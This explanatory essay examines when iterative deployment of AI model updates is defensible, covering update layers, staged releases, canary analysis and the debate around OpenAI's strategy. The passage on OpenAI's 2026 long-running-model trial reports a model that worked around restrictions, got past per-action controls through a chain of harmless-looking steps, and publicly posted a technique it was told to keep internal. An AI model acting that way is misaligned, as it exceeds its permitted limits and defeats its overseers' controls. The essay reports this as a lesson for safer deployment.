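# When is iterative deployment of model updates to live users defensible?

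## What is a model update, and how can it reach users?

A model update is any change that alters how a deployed AI model behaves for its users. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, large neural networks that write text a fragment at a time, and the companies that sell these products update the models often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list five changes to the models in ChatGPT between 3 and 18 March 2026. OpenAI revised its everyday model, GPT-5.3 Instant, then introduced a new reasoning model, withdrew the GPT-5.1 family, revised GPT-5.3 Instant again to cut teaser phrases from its answers, and added a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini.

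The most visible kind of update replaces one model with another. In November 2026, OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6 while its replacement, GPT-6.2, was still rolling out. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported complaints from users who thought the new model was worse. Users do not always choose to switch. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1, existing conversations continued on newer models. Many updates are much smaller, and several kinds do not change the model itself.

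### The layers that can change

A deployed chatbot or agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) has several parts, and the company can change each one separately.

The company first trains a network, called the base model, to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing. What the network learns is stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scores combine several reward signals, such as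 whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it, and the balance between these signals shapes the resulting assistant.

Retraining a base model is slow and costly, so a company that wants a warmer tone or fewer refusals usually does more post-training instead. OpenAI released five major updates of this sort to GPT-4o in the year after its May 2024 launch. Staff often tested many small adjustments separately, then merged them into a single candidate model. Good results for each adjustment do not show how the merged model will behave.

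An operator can change a chatbot's answers without changing the model's weights by editing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation and that users normally never see. Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot for 400,000 customers, and someone adds one line to its system prompt: "Answer in no more than 40 words." When a customer asked about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure tablets last week, the chatbot explained that ibuprofen can work against the tablets and strain the kidneys, asked what else the customer was taking, and suggested speaking to a pharmacist. Now it has room only for the explanation. The new line applies from every customer's next message, and most customers will notice only that the answers are pleasantly short.

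Something similar happened to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, an instruction was added to the agent's prompt on 16 April 2026. It limited the text between the agent's actions to 25 words and its final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. When users complained, engineers removed lines of the prompt one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

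Default settings form another layer, and most users keep them even when they are free to change them. One of the more important is reasoning effort, which governs how long a model works on a problem before it answers. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default from high to medium because long waits were making the program look frozen. Users soon reported that it seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices telling people that they could change the setting, but most stayed on medium until the company reversed the decision on 7 April. Companies can also change a default by accident. In January 2026, OpenAI meant to shorten two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings but also shortened a third, Extended, which it restored on 4 February, more than three weeks later.

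Tools let a model search the web, run code or act in other programs, and memory carries information from earlier conversations into new ones. An update at this layer changes what the model can do or what information it has. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* for September 2026 say that, for new connections to a user's health data, ChatGPT would by default use the data when relevant without asking each time, unless the user requested a sensitive action. Updates at this layer can also introduce faults, as one to Claude Code did in March 2026. To reduce computing costs, Anthropic meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn. The agent had less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

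The last component is the serving software and hardware, which run the weights and direct each request to a machine. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and aims for equal answer quality on all of them. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), three faults kept it from meeting that aim in August and September 2025. One misrouted requests and, at its worst hour, affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Another, a configuration error on the Google chips, corrupted text as the model produced it. The third was in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, and affected a smaller model for almost two weeks. The symptoms differed between platforms, so users' complaints did not point to a single cause.

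### Release routes

Before releasing an update, a company can run offline evaluations, which test the model without live users. A simple example is a set of mathematics problems with known answers. The company then has to decide who gets the update first.

One approach, "ship and fix", is to release the update to all users at once and repair faults as they appear. The repair may be a further change or a rollback, which returns users to the previous version. OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content. The update was meant to improve the length of the model's answers.

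The alternative is staged exposure, releasing the update to successively larger groups and deciding before each expansion whether to proceed. A gate is the evidence required before the update can move to the next stage. Some companies add a soak period, a minimum time the update must run at one stage, because some faults take days to appear. After the Claude Code episodes, Anthropic promised both soak periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence. Staging limits the blast radius, the number of people or systems a fault can reach before someone stops it. If the pharmacy had tried its 40-word rule on 1% of customers, the blast radius would have been 4,000 people instead of 400,000.

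The usual tool is a feature flag, a switch that turns a change on or off for chosen users without a new software release. In ordinary software, the program contains both the old and the new behaviour and checks on each request whether the flag is on for that user (Hodgson, 2017, *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*). Companies can release updates in five main ways, several of which depend on flags.

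| Route | Who meets the update first | How it goes on | How it goes off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at once | Everyone | The company replaces the old version or setting everywhere | A rollback or a repair, again everywhere |
| Random percentage | A sample of accounts, say 1% | A flag picks accounts by a rule applied to their ID numbers | The company sets the percentage to zero |
| Opt-in group | Volunteers | The user joins a test or changes a setting | The user leaves, or the company closes the test |
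| Customer or region | Certain subscription plans, businesses or countries | A flag checks the account's plan, organisation or location | The company takes the group off the list |
| Vetted access | People or organisations the company has chosen | The company approves them and grants permission | The company withdraws permission |

Random selection makes two kinds of comparison possible. In a canary release, a company gives the new version to some users for a limited time and compares their results with those of users still on the old version. In an A/B test, it assigns users at random to two versions and compares the results. Google's *Canarying Releases* calls canarying "effectively an A/B testing process", and the two differ mostly in purpose. Companies use canaries to catch damage before it spreads, whereas product teams generally run A/B tests to find out which version people prefer.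 For example, when OpenAI A/B tests new ChatGPT models, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between paired answers, and patterns of use.

The other partial routes select people who may not resemble the rest, which is why Hodgson separates canary releases from releases to staff or beta testers. In September 2026 OpenAI offered its GPT-6.1 Sol model first to subscribers on its Pro plans, which start at $100 a month. If the model suited them, that was weak evidence that it would suit a teenager on a free account. Opt-in groups have the same weakness, though volunteers at least know they are trying something unfinished.

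Companies often release updates by customer or region for reasons besides safety, such as local law, scarce computing capacity, or a business's wish to control its own software. When OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working between conversations, it excluded Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom from the launch and kept the feature off by default for large organisations. Software developers who build on a model can also hold back an update themselves. Anthropic lets them specify a pinned snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model. For older Claude models, it also offers a short name that points to the latest snapshot. Pinning protects against only some updates. For example, the 2025 faults in Anthropic's serving systems degraded answers from models whose names had not changed.

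Vetted access is the narrowest of the five routes. GPT-6 Astra went to a limited group of organisations on 3 September 2026, with wider availability planned within days. Academic laboratories that want GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model, must get trusted-access approval.

A gradual rollout does not always include a check that could stop it. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 in ChatGPT to paying users and announced that free users would start to get it the next day. Releasing it in that order spreads the server load and gives engineers a night to notice major problems. It counts as staged exposure only if someone reviewed evidence from the first group and was prepared to hold back the release to the second.

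The routes also differ in how fast a company can reverse an update. Turning off a flag can take moments if the old version is still running beside the new one. Replacing a model across a whole service takes longer. When OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025, the full rollback took around 24 hours, although the company had changed the system prompt the night before to reduce the harm.

### Two meanings of iterative deployment

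AI companies often say they practice iterative deployment, meaning they release systems to users early and repeatedly, and use what they learn to correct the current system and prepare the next one. The term covers two activities that need separate justification.

The first is the release of successive generations of models. This is the main sense in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which a former head of policy research at the company criticized (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI at first withheld its early model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It later came to think that it should release each system to the public in turn, so that developers could study real use and society could adjust. That adjustment takes months or years.

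The second activity is continually changing and repairing a product already in use. An update may be a revised set of weights or a single line of a prompt, and each cycle can take days. The rollback of o4-mini and the changes to Claude Code are examples.

A company can do either without the other. It could publish a new generation every year and still spend months offering each one only to vetted users and small random samples of users. OpenAI allows for something like this, since it expects it may limit some future models to trusted users or constrained settings. Another company might keep the same model for years while pushing changes to all its users every day.

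So an argument for the first activity does not automatically support the second. Society may well gain time to adapt when new abilities arrive gradually and in public view, but it gains no such time from a compiler fault or an unannounced shift in tone. The claim that developers learn from real use does apply to both, because some faults appear only there. But a developer can also learn from 1% of users, and how much the other 99% would add depends on the fault.

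Delaying an update can also harm users. If the pharmacy's chatbot has been giving a wrong dose and an engineer has a correction ready, releasing it to only 1% of customers for a week leaves the rest with the wrong dose for that week. For the 40-word rule, the same delay would have done the company almost no harm. The choice between releasing at once and releasing in stages therefore has to start from the particular change and what justifies exposing live users to faults that more testing or a smaller release might have caught.

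## What is the case for shipping early and fixing what breaks?

A company can defend exposing live users to an imperfect update if use will reveal faults that tests would miss, and if it can repair those faults before they do much harm. OpenAI has defended a version of this idea for years, in blog posts and policy documents that each give part of the reasoning. In its strongest form the argument has five premises:

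1. Tests cannot foresee real use. People bring purposes, phrasing and circumstances that no test writer thought of, so some faults appear only after release.
2. Faults show quickly in use. When many people use a model every day, a fault soon produces complaints or a visible change in the monitoring data.
3. The faults are small and repairable. Each does limited harm before the company notices it, and a correction or a rollback puts things right.
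4. The lessons carry over. What the company learns from this model makes the next one safer, and it learns while mistakes are still cheap.
5. Delay has a cost. Every extra week of testing withholds benefits from users, and if the update is itself a repair, it leaves them with a fault the company already knows how to fix.

If all five are true, a company that keeps testing gives up knowledge and benefits for little added safety, so it should release early and correct what goes wrong.

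### GPT-2 and the first API

OpenAI used a cautious form of this approach before it had a name for it. In 2019 it released the weights of GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, instead of all at once. According to *Staged release*, a later post on the method, a version with 124 million parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) came out in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In May OpenAI also published sample text from all four sizes, so that researchers could train people and software to recognise machine-written text before the largest model was out. OpenAI could not take back weights it had published, but during each pause it could still decide not to publish the next size.

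With GPT-3, OpenAI instead kept the weights and, from June 2020, let developers send requests to the model through an API, a programming interface. This meant the company could watch how people used the model and cut off anyone who abused it.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is the best evidence that deployment reveals what tests miss, because it compares the misuse staff had predicted with what they found in nearly two years of live use. They had worried most about influence operations (organised disinformation campaigns) and about people using Codex, a model that writes programs, to produce malware, and had built their guidelines and detection systems around those fears. OpenAI then caught and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including sending spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist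 fantasies. The company had either not anticipated these uses or not expected them to be so common.

At least one early safeguard turned out to address the wrong risk. OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output because people in past influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand. It later ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the caps had little effect on policy violations. Staff came to suspect that short posts, which amplify misleading content or increase engagement with it, could be the greater risk.

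Real use also exposed weaknesses in the academic benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that OpenAI had relied on. Some measured one narrow thing, such as gender bias about occupations, while others grouped every kind of harm as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers were asking the model to write. Some left out erotic content, which in practice tended to accompany misuse. OpenAI built its own measures and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories), and in this case it carried the lessons into later models by using the classifiers to filter their training text.

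The record is incomplete because OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and it admitted that trying to measure wider social effects had often left it with more questions than answers. It knew, for example, that copywriters were working faster and that some had lost work, but it didn't know the net effect on jobs. The company had also widened access gradually. GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT both began as private betas, and OpenAI ended the waiting list only once it was more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. So the best evidence for learning from use comes from something close to staged exposure.

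### From experience to principle

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), OpenAI turned this experience into a policy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that planning without real-world evidence would not work because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Deploying weaker systems first would leave fewer situations in which developers had "one shot to get it right" and give people time to decide what they wanted from the technology while the stakes were relatively low.

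In the same document, OpenAI wrote that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. It gave three examples of harms: empowering malicious actors, causing social and economic disruption, and accelerating an unsafe race. It did not set a threshold or say what evidence would show that the balance had shifted.

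The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's procedure for severe risks, provides part of the missing threshold. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At a "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. In an earlier draft, OpenAI (2023) credited iterative deployment with improving its safety infrastructure, but the finished version rules out releasing the most dangerous models first and fixing them later.

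OpenAI made the most confident version of this argument in the principles it published in 2025, which contrast two ways AGI could arrive. If it arrives in a single jump, today's systems are only practice, and developers should treat them with more caution than their power warrants, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. If AGI is instead one point in a series of steadily more useful systems, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

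Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this history. He had worked on the GPT-2 release and was first author of the 2022 account of misuse, so he did not oppose learning from deployment. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Brundage said that nobody had based the caution over GPT-2 on a belief in sudden jumps. OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, so it was already practising iterative deployment. Brundage worried that if GPT-2 became the standard example of needless alarm, anyone who wanted to hold back a later model would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would keep shipping.

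A defender of OpenAI can reply that the feared misuse of GPT-2 never came, and that many academics had predicted in 2019 that it wouldn't. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the worry "misplaced" in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), but he also credited it with leading the company to discover iterative deployment, and so conceded much of Brundage's history. The harmless outcome also doesn't settle much, because a precaution can be right even if the danger never appears. Mowshowitz (2025), in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, points out that nobody knew in advance what the full model would do in public, and that releasing it in stages was a way to find out while OpenAI could still stop.

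### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI still defends iterative deployment, but with more conditions than in 2025. In January 2026, Ziad Reslan of its product policy staff explained the rationale on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Reslan, 2026) and took questions about whether the strategy had always worked as intended. In April, Altman described it as a way for society to understand and absorb each level of capability in turn, but added that it was not OpenAI's only safety strategy. He said the company should err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax constraints as evidence came in, and that it might sometimes have to work with governments on serious safety problems before going further.

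OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) is the fullest recent statement of this case. OpenAI had given staff limited, monitored access to a model that could work by itself for very long periods. The model sometimes worked around restrictions in ways that the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions instead of single steps. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier episodes with the new safeguards. They caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor.

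OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior" and that developers must therefore combine testing with close monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back. The episode supports that conclusion well, since OpenAI could build the new tests and replays only because the failures had happened in actual use. But the users were its own staff, and the company found the faults before it expanded access.

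Other decisions that year suggest the same thing. In June, OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 so that the government could vet it, according to Riley's *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and public release. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from the end of that month, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

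### How well the premises hold

After the episodes of 2022 and 2026, it is hard to dispute that tests miss some faults, but this doesn't show that no test could have found them. The broader tests that exposed the harm from Claude Code's word limit needed no live users, and Anthropic could have run them before the release. Simulated conversations may catch more of the faults that tests now miss. The case for shipping early can therefore safely assume only that some faults will remain after a company has run the tests it can reasonably run.

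The claim that faults show quickly is more vulnerable. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (Wentworth, 2022) describes the usual engineering loop of trying a design, seeing what goes wrong, and trying again. The loop breaks if nobody can see what goes wrong. John Wentworth, who researches how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently, so the dashboard improves, but customers have the same trouble and the remaining faults are harder to find. Wentworth thinks training a model on human ratings has a similar effect, since it removes the faults that raters notice and favours behaviour whose faults they overlook.

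Other faults stay hidden because they take years to appear, or because nobody thinks to look. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and only a large test lasting decades would have revealed the harm. An AI company that monitors complaints for two weeks would miss any comparable effect of a chatbot on its users' judgement or habits.

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) argues, in reply to Wentworth, that careful trial and error could produce a powerful AI that reliably accepts correction, a much harder problem than updating a product. The three main dangers it lists are a sudden jump in ability, deception by the AI, and confusion among the developers about their aims. It puts the odds of getting past them at roughly 75%, 50% and 30%, which multiply to about 11%. The post therefore claims only that success is possible, and it calls trying to build a superintelligence this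 way reckless. Wentworth replied that people who use an easy measurement to judge something hidden are usually not measuring what they think they are, though he allowed an exception for fields in which enough customers can recognise a bad product.

Many model updates fall under that exception. Programmers noticed and reported that Claude Code had become forgetful. But a customer of the pharmacy with the 40-word rule can't know that last week's chatbot would have asked about other medicines. Even visible faults can take weeks to fix. Anthropic took almost five weeks to reverse Claude Code's lower default for reasoning effort.

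Whether faults are small and repairable depends on the update. *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, a reply to the 2025 principles, argues that learning by trial fails when the first serious error leaves no chance to try again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published the reply in a series where each piece gives only its author's views. The author argues that scientific curiosity does not oblige anyone to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone. OpenAI hopes that more capable systems will help it solve the alignment problem, but nobody knows how capable a system must be to do that, how capable it must be to cause a catastrophe, or whether there is any gap between the two. The author writes that OpenAI's strategy is lethal if the company has misjudged those thresholds.

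OpenAI can answer that deploying weaker systems early is meant to prevent this situation. Even if a developer has only one chance at the critical moment, some of what it learns beforehand can still be useful. Altman also told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI's answer works only if the company can recognise the dangerous system before releasing it. Zvi Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for now on that condition, and says a developer must use the practice partly to work out when to stop.

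MIRI's objection applies strongly to releasing a far more capable model and hardly at all to changing a chatbot's tone. Between those extremes are ordinary harms that a later fix can't undo, such as a wrong dose that someone has already taken. OpenAI saw a mild case in its trial of the long-running model, which publicly posted a technique it had been told to share only inside the company. Staff quickly closed the submission, but others had already seen the technique and built on it.

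How far lessons from one release apply to the next depends on how much changes between them. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's systems always fit that description. OpenAI had written in 2025 that insights from earlier models and training methods were useful but "not definitive" for later ones. In the trial of the long-running model, for example, controls that approved or blocked one action at a time were no longer enough. They had suited earlier assistants, but this model could reach a forbidden result through a series of acceptable-looking steps. Mowshowitz expects more safety methods to fail like this, and fears they will do so at about the time when failures become more dangerous.

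As the MIRI author notes, progress can follow a predictable curve and still be too fast to manage. OpenAI expected the world to change more with AGI than it has since the 1500s, starting within a few years. The premise is strongest for small revisions to a familiar model, where last month's experience is a fair guide to this month's risks.

Altman has publicly argued for the last premise, that delay withholds benefits. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he said the world should accept some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits of AI far outweigh them. He made an exception for "catastrophic risks", according to *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). For a single update, though, the company has to know that delay would withhold a benefit. It knows this when an engineer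 has found a wrong dose and written the correction. When it wants to try a new personality or a new model, both the benefit and the harm are forecasts. The company also profits from releasing early, so it has a reason to overestimate the benefit. Mowshowitz sees iterative deployment as mainly a business decision that, at present, safety also happens to support.

That uncertainty brings back Brundage's complaint about the burden of proof. Brundage and the MIRI author both think that a company that says it is building something possibly lethal should have to show that it isn't lethal. Hamza Chaudhry, of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, went further and told Nolan that OpenAI's approach was "reckless experimenting on the public". OpenAI has since accepted part of the burden. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers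 should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing a frontier reinforcement learning run. That proposal concerns the training of the most advanced models, so it would not apply to a new default setting or a line in a system prompt.

### When the argument goes through

Exposing live users to an update is defensible when all of the following conditions hold. The company has already run the tests that could easily have found the likely faults. Users or monitors would notice the remaining ones within days, and someone with the authority to act is watching. No likely fault would do serious harm before then, and the old version is still available. The update is similar enough to earlier ones for past experience to be a guide, and users would lose something definite by waiting. The pharmacy's correction to a wrong dose nearly meets all of these conditions, but the 40-word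 rule does not, because customers cannot see a missing warning and would lose little by waiting.

A company that meets these conditions is justified in learning from use, but it can also do so by releasing the update in stages. Suppose each of the pharmacy's 400,000 customers asks one question a day, and an update spoils one answer in a thousand. Releasing it to 1% of customers would produce about four bad answers a day, compared with about 400 if everyone had it. The company can discover the fault either way, but the smaller release harms a hundredth as many people.

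Very rare faults are harder to catch with a small group. If the update spoils one answer in 400,000, the small group will encounter the fault about once in a hundred days, and the full population about once a day. But staged exposure also reaches the full population eventually, after the company has had a chance to remove the common faults.

Staging can still be more trouble than it is worth. *Staged release* is sceptical of it for models that improve only slightly on what is already available, and considers it superfluous if a company does everything else well, including risk assessment and monitoring for misuse. It adds that no laboratory yet seemed to do all of that very well. A company that wants to skip the stages therefore has to show that they would catch little, or that users would lose more from the delay than they would gain from the stages.

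## What do canary releases and feature flags protect against?

A staged release helps only if the first group's results reveal a fault before everyone else gets the update. Companies that run large online services have worked on this problem for much longer than AI companies. They have a strong reason to. Google finds that most of its incidents begin when someone releases a new program or changes the settings of an existing one.

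### How a canary release works

Suppose engineers have rewritten the software behind an online shop. They first send a small part of the traffic, perhaps 5%, to the new version. This part is called the canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas early. The canary has to match the full release in conditions such as load, as well as in its mix of customers. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs at three in the morning can miss them.

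The engineers also have to decide whether to split traffic by request or by account. If they assign each request separately, a customer may get one page from the new version and the next from the old one. Google warns that the first response can then change the second request, so a fault in the canary also affects the control group. Assigning each account to a single version avoids much of this.

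The next step is to keep a control group on the old version over the same period and record the two groups separately. Google gives the example of a new version that fails 20% of requests. If it receives only 5% of traffic, 1% of all requests fail. This is much better for users than releasing it to everyone, but a 1% error rate may look like ordinary noise on a chart of the whole service. Splitting the same data by version shows a 20% error rate for the new version and almost no errors for the old one.

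Engineers then choose which metrics to compare. Google recommends ranking metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice, and keeping the top few, perhaps no more than a dozen. For the shop, these would be the share of requests that fail and the time each response takes. Memory use is a weaker choice because it can rise without affecting anyone. Noisy metrics cause false alarms that stop good releases, and engineers who see too many false alarms start to ignore the canary or turn it off.

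Even a count of failures can be misleading. A "page not found" error may occur because the server has lost a page or just because somebody shared a mistyped link. An hourly total is also the wrong measure for a 30-minute canary because it includes errors from before the canary began.

Finally, the engineers compare the groups and decide whether to advance, hold or roll back. Google suggests doing this in several stages, starting with a very small canary that the engineers judge on crashes and outright failures, then moving to a larger one for subtler measures.

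Google automates much of the comparison between canary and control machines. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a system that evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. A release tool installs the change on a few machines and specifies which machines form the canary and which the control. The system needs at least five minutes of data in practice. It tests whether the canary is "meaningfully worse" than the control, not whether the service is healthy in absolute terms, and returns a pass or fail. If any check fails, the whole evaluation fails, and the release tool can roll the change back or alert an engineer.

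The system also learns from earlier releases which differences are normal for each service and doesn't stop a release over them. But if engineers keep retrying a dangerous release, the system eventually treats the fault as normal and lets it through. Engineers have also overridden correct warnings and released broken versions, which Davidovič and Beyer attribute largely to mistrust of complicated automation.

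Google's team estimated that the system had probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. The team also found noticeably more reports of such outages from groups that didn't use the system. Neither finding comes from an experiment, and groups that skip the checks may be less careful in other ways. The team had considered deliberately ignoring some failed checks to see what damage followed, but expected too many other factors to affect the size of each outage.

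### Why the control group has to run at the same time

A simpler design is to replace the old version everywhere and compare the service before and after. Google considers this risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change in any metric. If the shop releases its new version on a Monday, it compares weekday customers with weekend customers and can't tell which differences come from the software.

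Microsoft has the same problem with Azure, its cloud service. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) explain in *Gandalf* that a customer may create many virtual machines on weekdays and few at weekends, so failed requests rise and fall with the working week. In another case, computers in more than 200 Azure clusters showed faults after an operating system update, but they had shown the same faults before it because of a firmware defect.

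A concurrent control group removes most of this confusion, since a busy Monday affects both groups alike. But the groups often share databases and networks. If the new version overloads a shared database, both groups slow down and the comparison shows no difference. Google therefore advises also checking the service against fixed targets.

### How much harm a small first group prevents

Google's 5% release reduces failures by a factor of twenty while it lasts. To compare whole release plans, a company also has to count time. It can do this in user-days, where one user-day is one user exposed to a fault for one day. If a company releases a faulty update to 1% of its users for seven days, the average exposure across all its users is 0.01 × 7 = 0.07 days. If it releases the update to everyone and reverses it after three days, the average is 3 days, about 43 times as much. For the pharmacy chain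 with 400,000 customers, the totals are 28,000 and 1.2 million user-days.

But releasing an update to a smaller group does not always reduce the risk. In *SQR*, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), who worked on experiments at LinkedIn, define the risk of a stage as the size of the update's effect multiplied by the share of traffic it touches and the share of users who have it. They set a minimum for both shares, so that a very bad update counts as too risky even if few people would encounter it.

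They also give the example of an update that costs the company 1% of its revenue. A release to 10% of users is too small to detect that loss even after two weeks. A release to 50% can detect it in two days and loses less money, because exposing half the users for two days equals one day of full exposure, while exposing a tenth of them for 14 days equals 1.4 days.

The 43-fold saving also assumes that the canary always reveals the fault. A rough formula drops that assumption. For an update that contains a fault:

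**Expected harm ≈ N · h · [f · t + (1 − d) · T]**

Here N is the number of users and h is the harm the fault does per user-day. The canary contains a share f of the users and lasts t days, so f · t is the exposure during the canary. The canary reveals the fault with probability d. If it doesn't, the company releases the update to everyone and then takes T days to discover the fault and reverse the update.

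For the earlier pharmacy update that spoils one answer in a thousand, N · h is 400 bad answers a day. With a 1% canary for seven days, and three days to reverse a full release, the formula gives these results:

| Release plan | Exposure per user, in days | Expected bad answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone at once | 3 | 1,200 |
| Canary that always reveals the fault (d = 1) | 0.07 | 28 |
| Canary that reveals it nine times in ten (d = 0.9) | 0.07 + 0.3 = 0.37 | 148 |
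| Canary that cannot reveal it (d = 0) | 0.07 + 3 = 3.07 | 1,228 |

With d at 0.9, staging reduces the expected harm about eightfold instead of 43-fold. Most of the remaining harm comes from the one time in ten that the canary misses the fault, so better detection reduces harm more than a smaller canary group does. Halving the group would prevent 14 bad answers, while raising d from 0.9 to 0.95 would prevent 60.

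When d is zero, staging gives no protection. It does slightly more harm than releasing to everyone at once, because the company exposes 1% of its customers for a week without learning anything.

In practice, a blind canary can be worse than the table suggests, because d and T are linked. If a company misses a fault because the first group was too small, the full release will soon reveal it. But if the metrics can't detect the fault at all, they won't detect it in 400,000 customers either, and T may be months instead of three days. The formula also leaves out any harm that outlasts the update.

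### What a canary can detect

For crashes and outright failures, d can be close to 1. Li and colleagues describe Gandalf, which monitors releases across Azure, where engineers start more than 300 a day. Over eight months of releases to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures early, and no bad release caused a major outage. About 92% of its alarms for that software were correct. For the services that manage the cloud, it missed two faults while monitoring more than 1,200 regional releases.

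Most catastrophic faults in Azure appear within an hour of a release. Some take longer because only a particular customer action triggers them, and one was discovered only after more than 32 hours, without any obvious spike. Microsoft therefore runs a quick analysis of the first hour and a slower one that covers 30 days.

Waiting doesn't help if nothing sets off the fault during the rollout. On 29 May 2025, Google added a new check to Service Control, a system that enforces customers' usage limits on its cloud. Engineers released the code region by region, as good practice requires. But the faulty part needed a policy change to activate it, so it never ran during the rollout, according to the extracts from Google's incident report that Willison (2025) published. The rollout's d for this fault was therefore zero. On 12 June, a policy change arrived with some fields left blank by mistake. It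 spread to every region within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly around the world.

In its report on a weekend outage, Google partly blamed the lack of a feature flag. The company usually turns on flagged features region by region and project by project, starting with internal projects. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* quotes Google as saying that a flag would have let it catch the fault early.

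Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (2025) questions that view because the fault had stayed hidden in live use for two weeks. The objection is a good one on the published facts. A flag would have limited the crash to a few projects if only those projects had the feature on when the blank policy arrived. If Google had already turned the feature on everywhere, the crash would still have been global, although engineers might have ended it sooner by turning the feature off.

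### Updates that skipped the stages

CrowdStrike, a security company, and Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the web, released their software in stages. Their worst recent outages came from configuration updates, which they sent to everyone at once. The system prompt is a chatbot's nearest equivalent to this configuration.

CrowdStrike's sensor is a program that watches customers' computers for attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of the sensor went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The data files that describe new kinds of attack did not go through these stages. The company released one of these files at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, and Windows machines that loaded it crashed.

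Engineers withdrew the file 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that by then it had affected 8.5 million machines. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. Withdrawing the file did not fix machines that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand.

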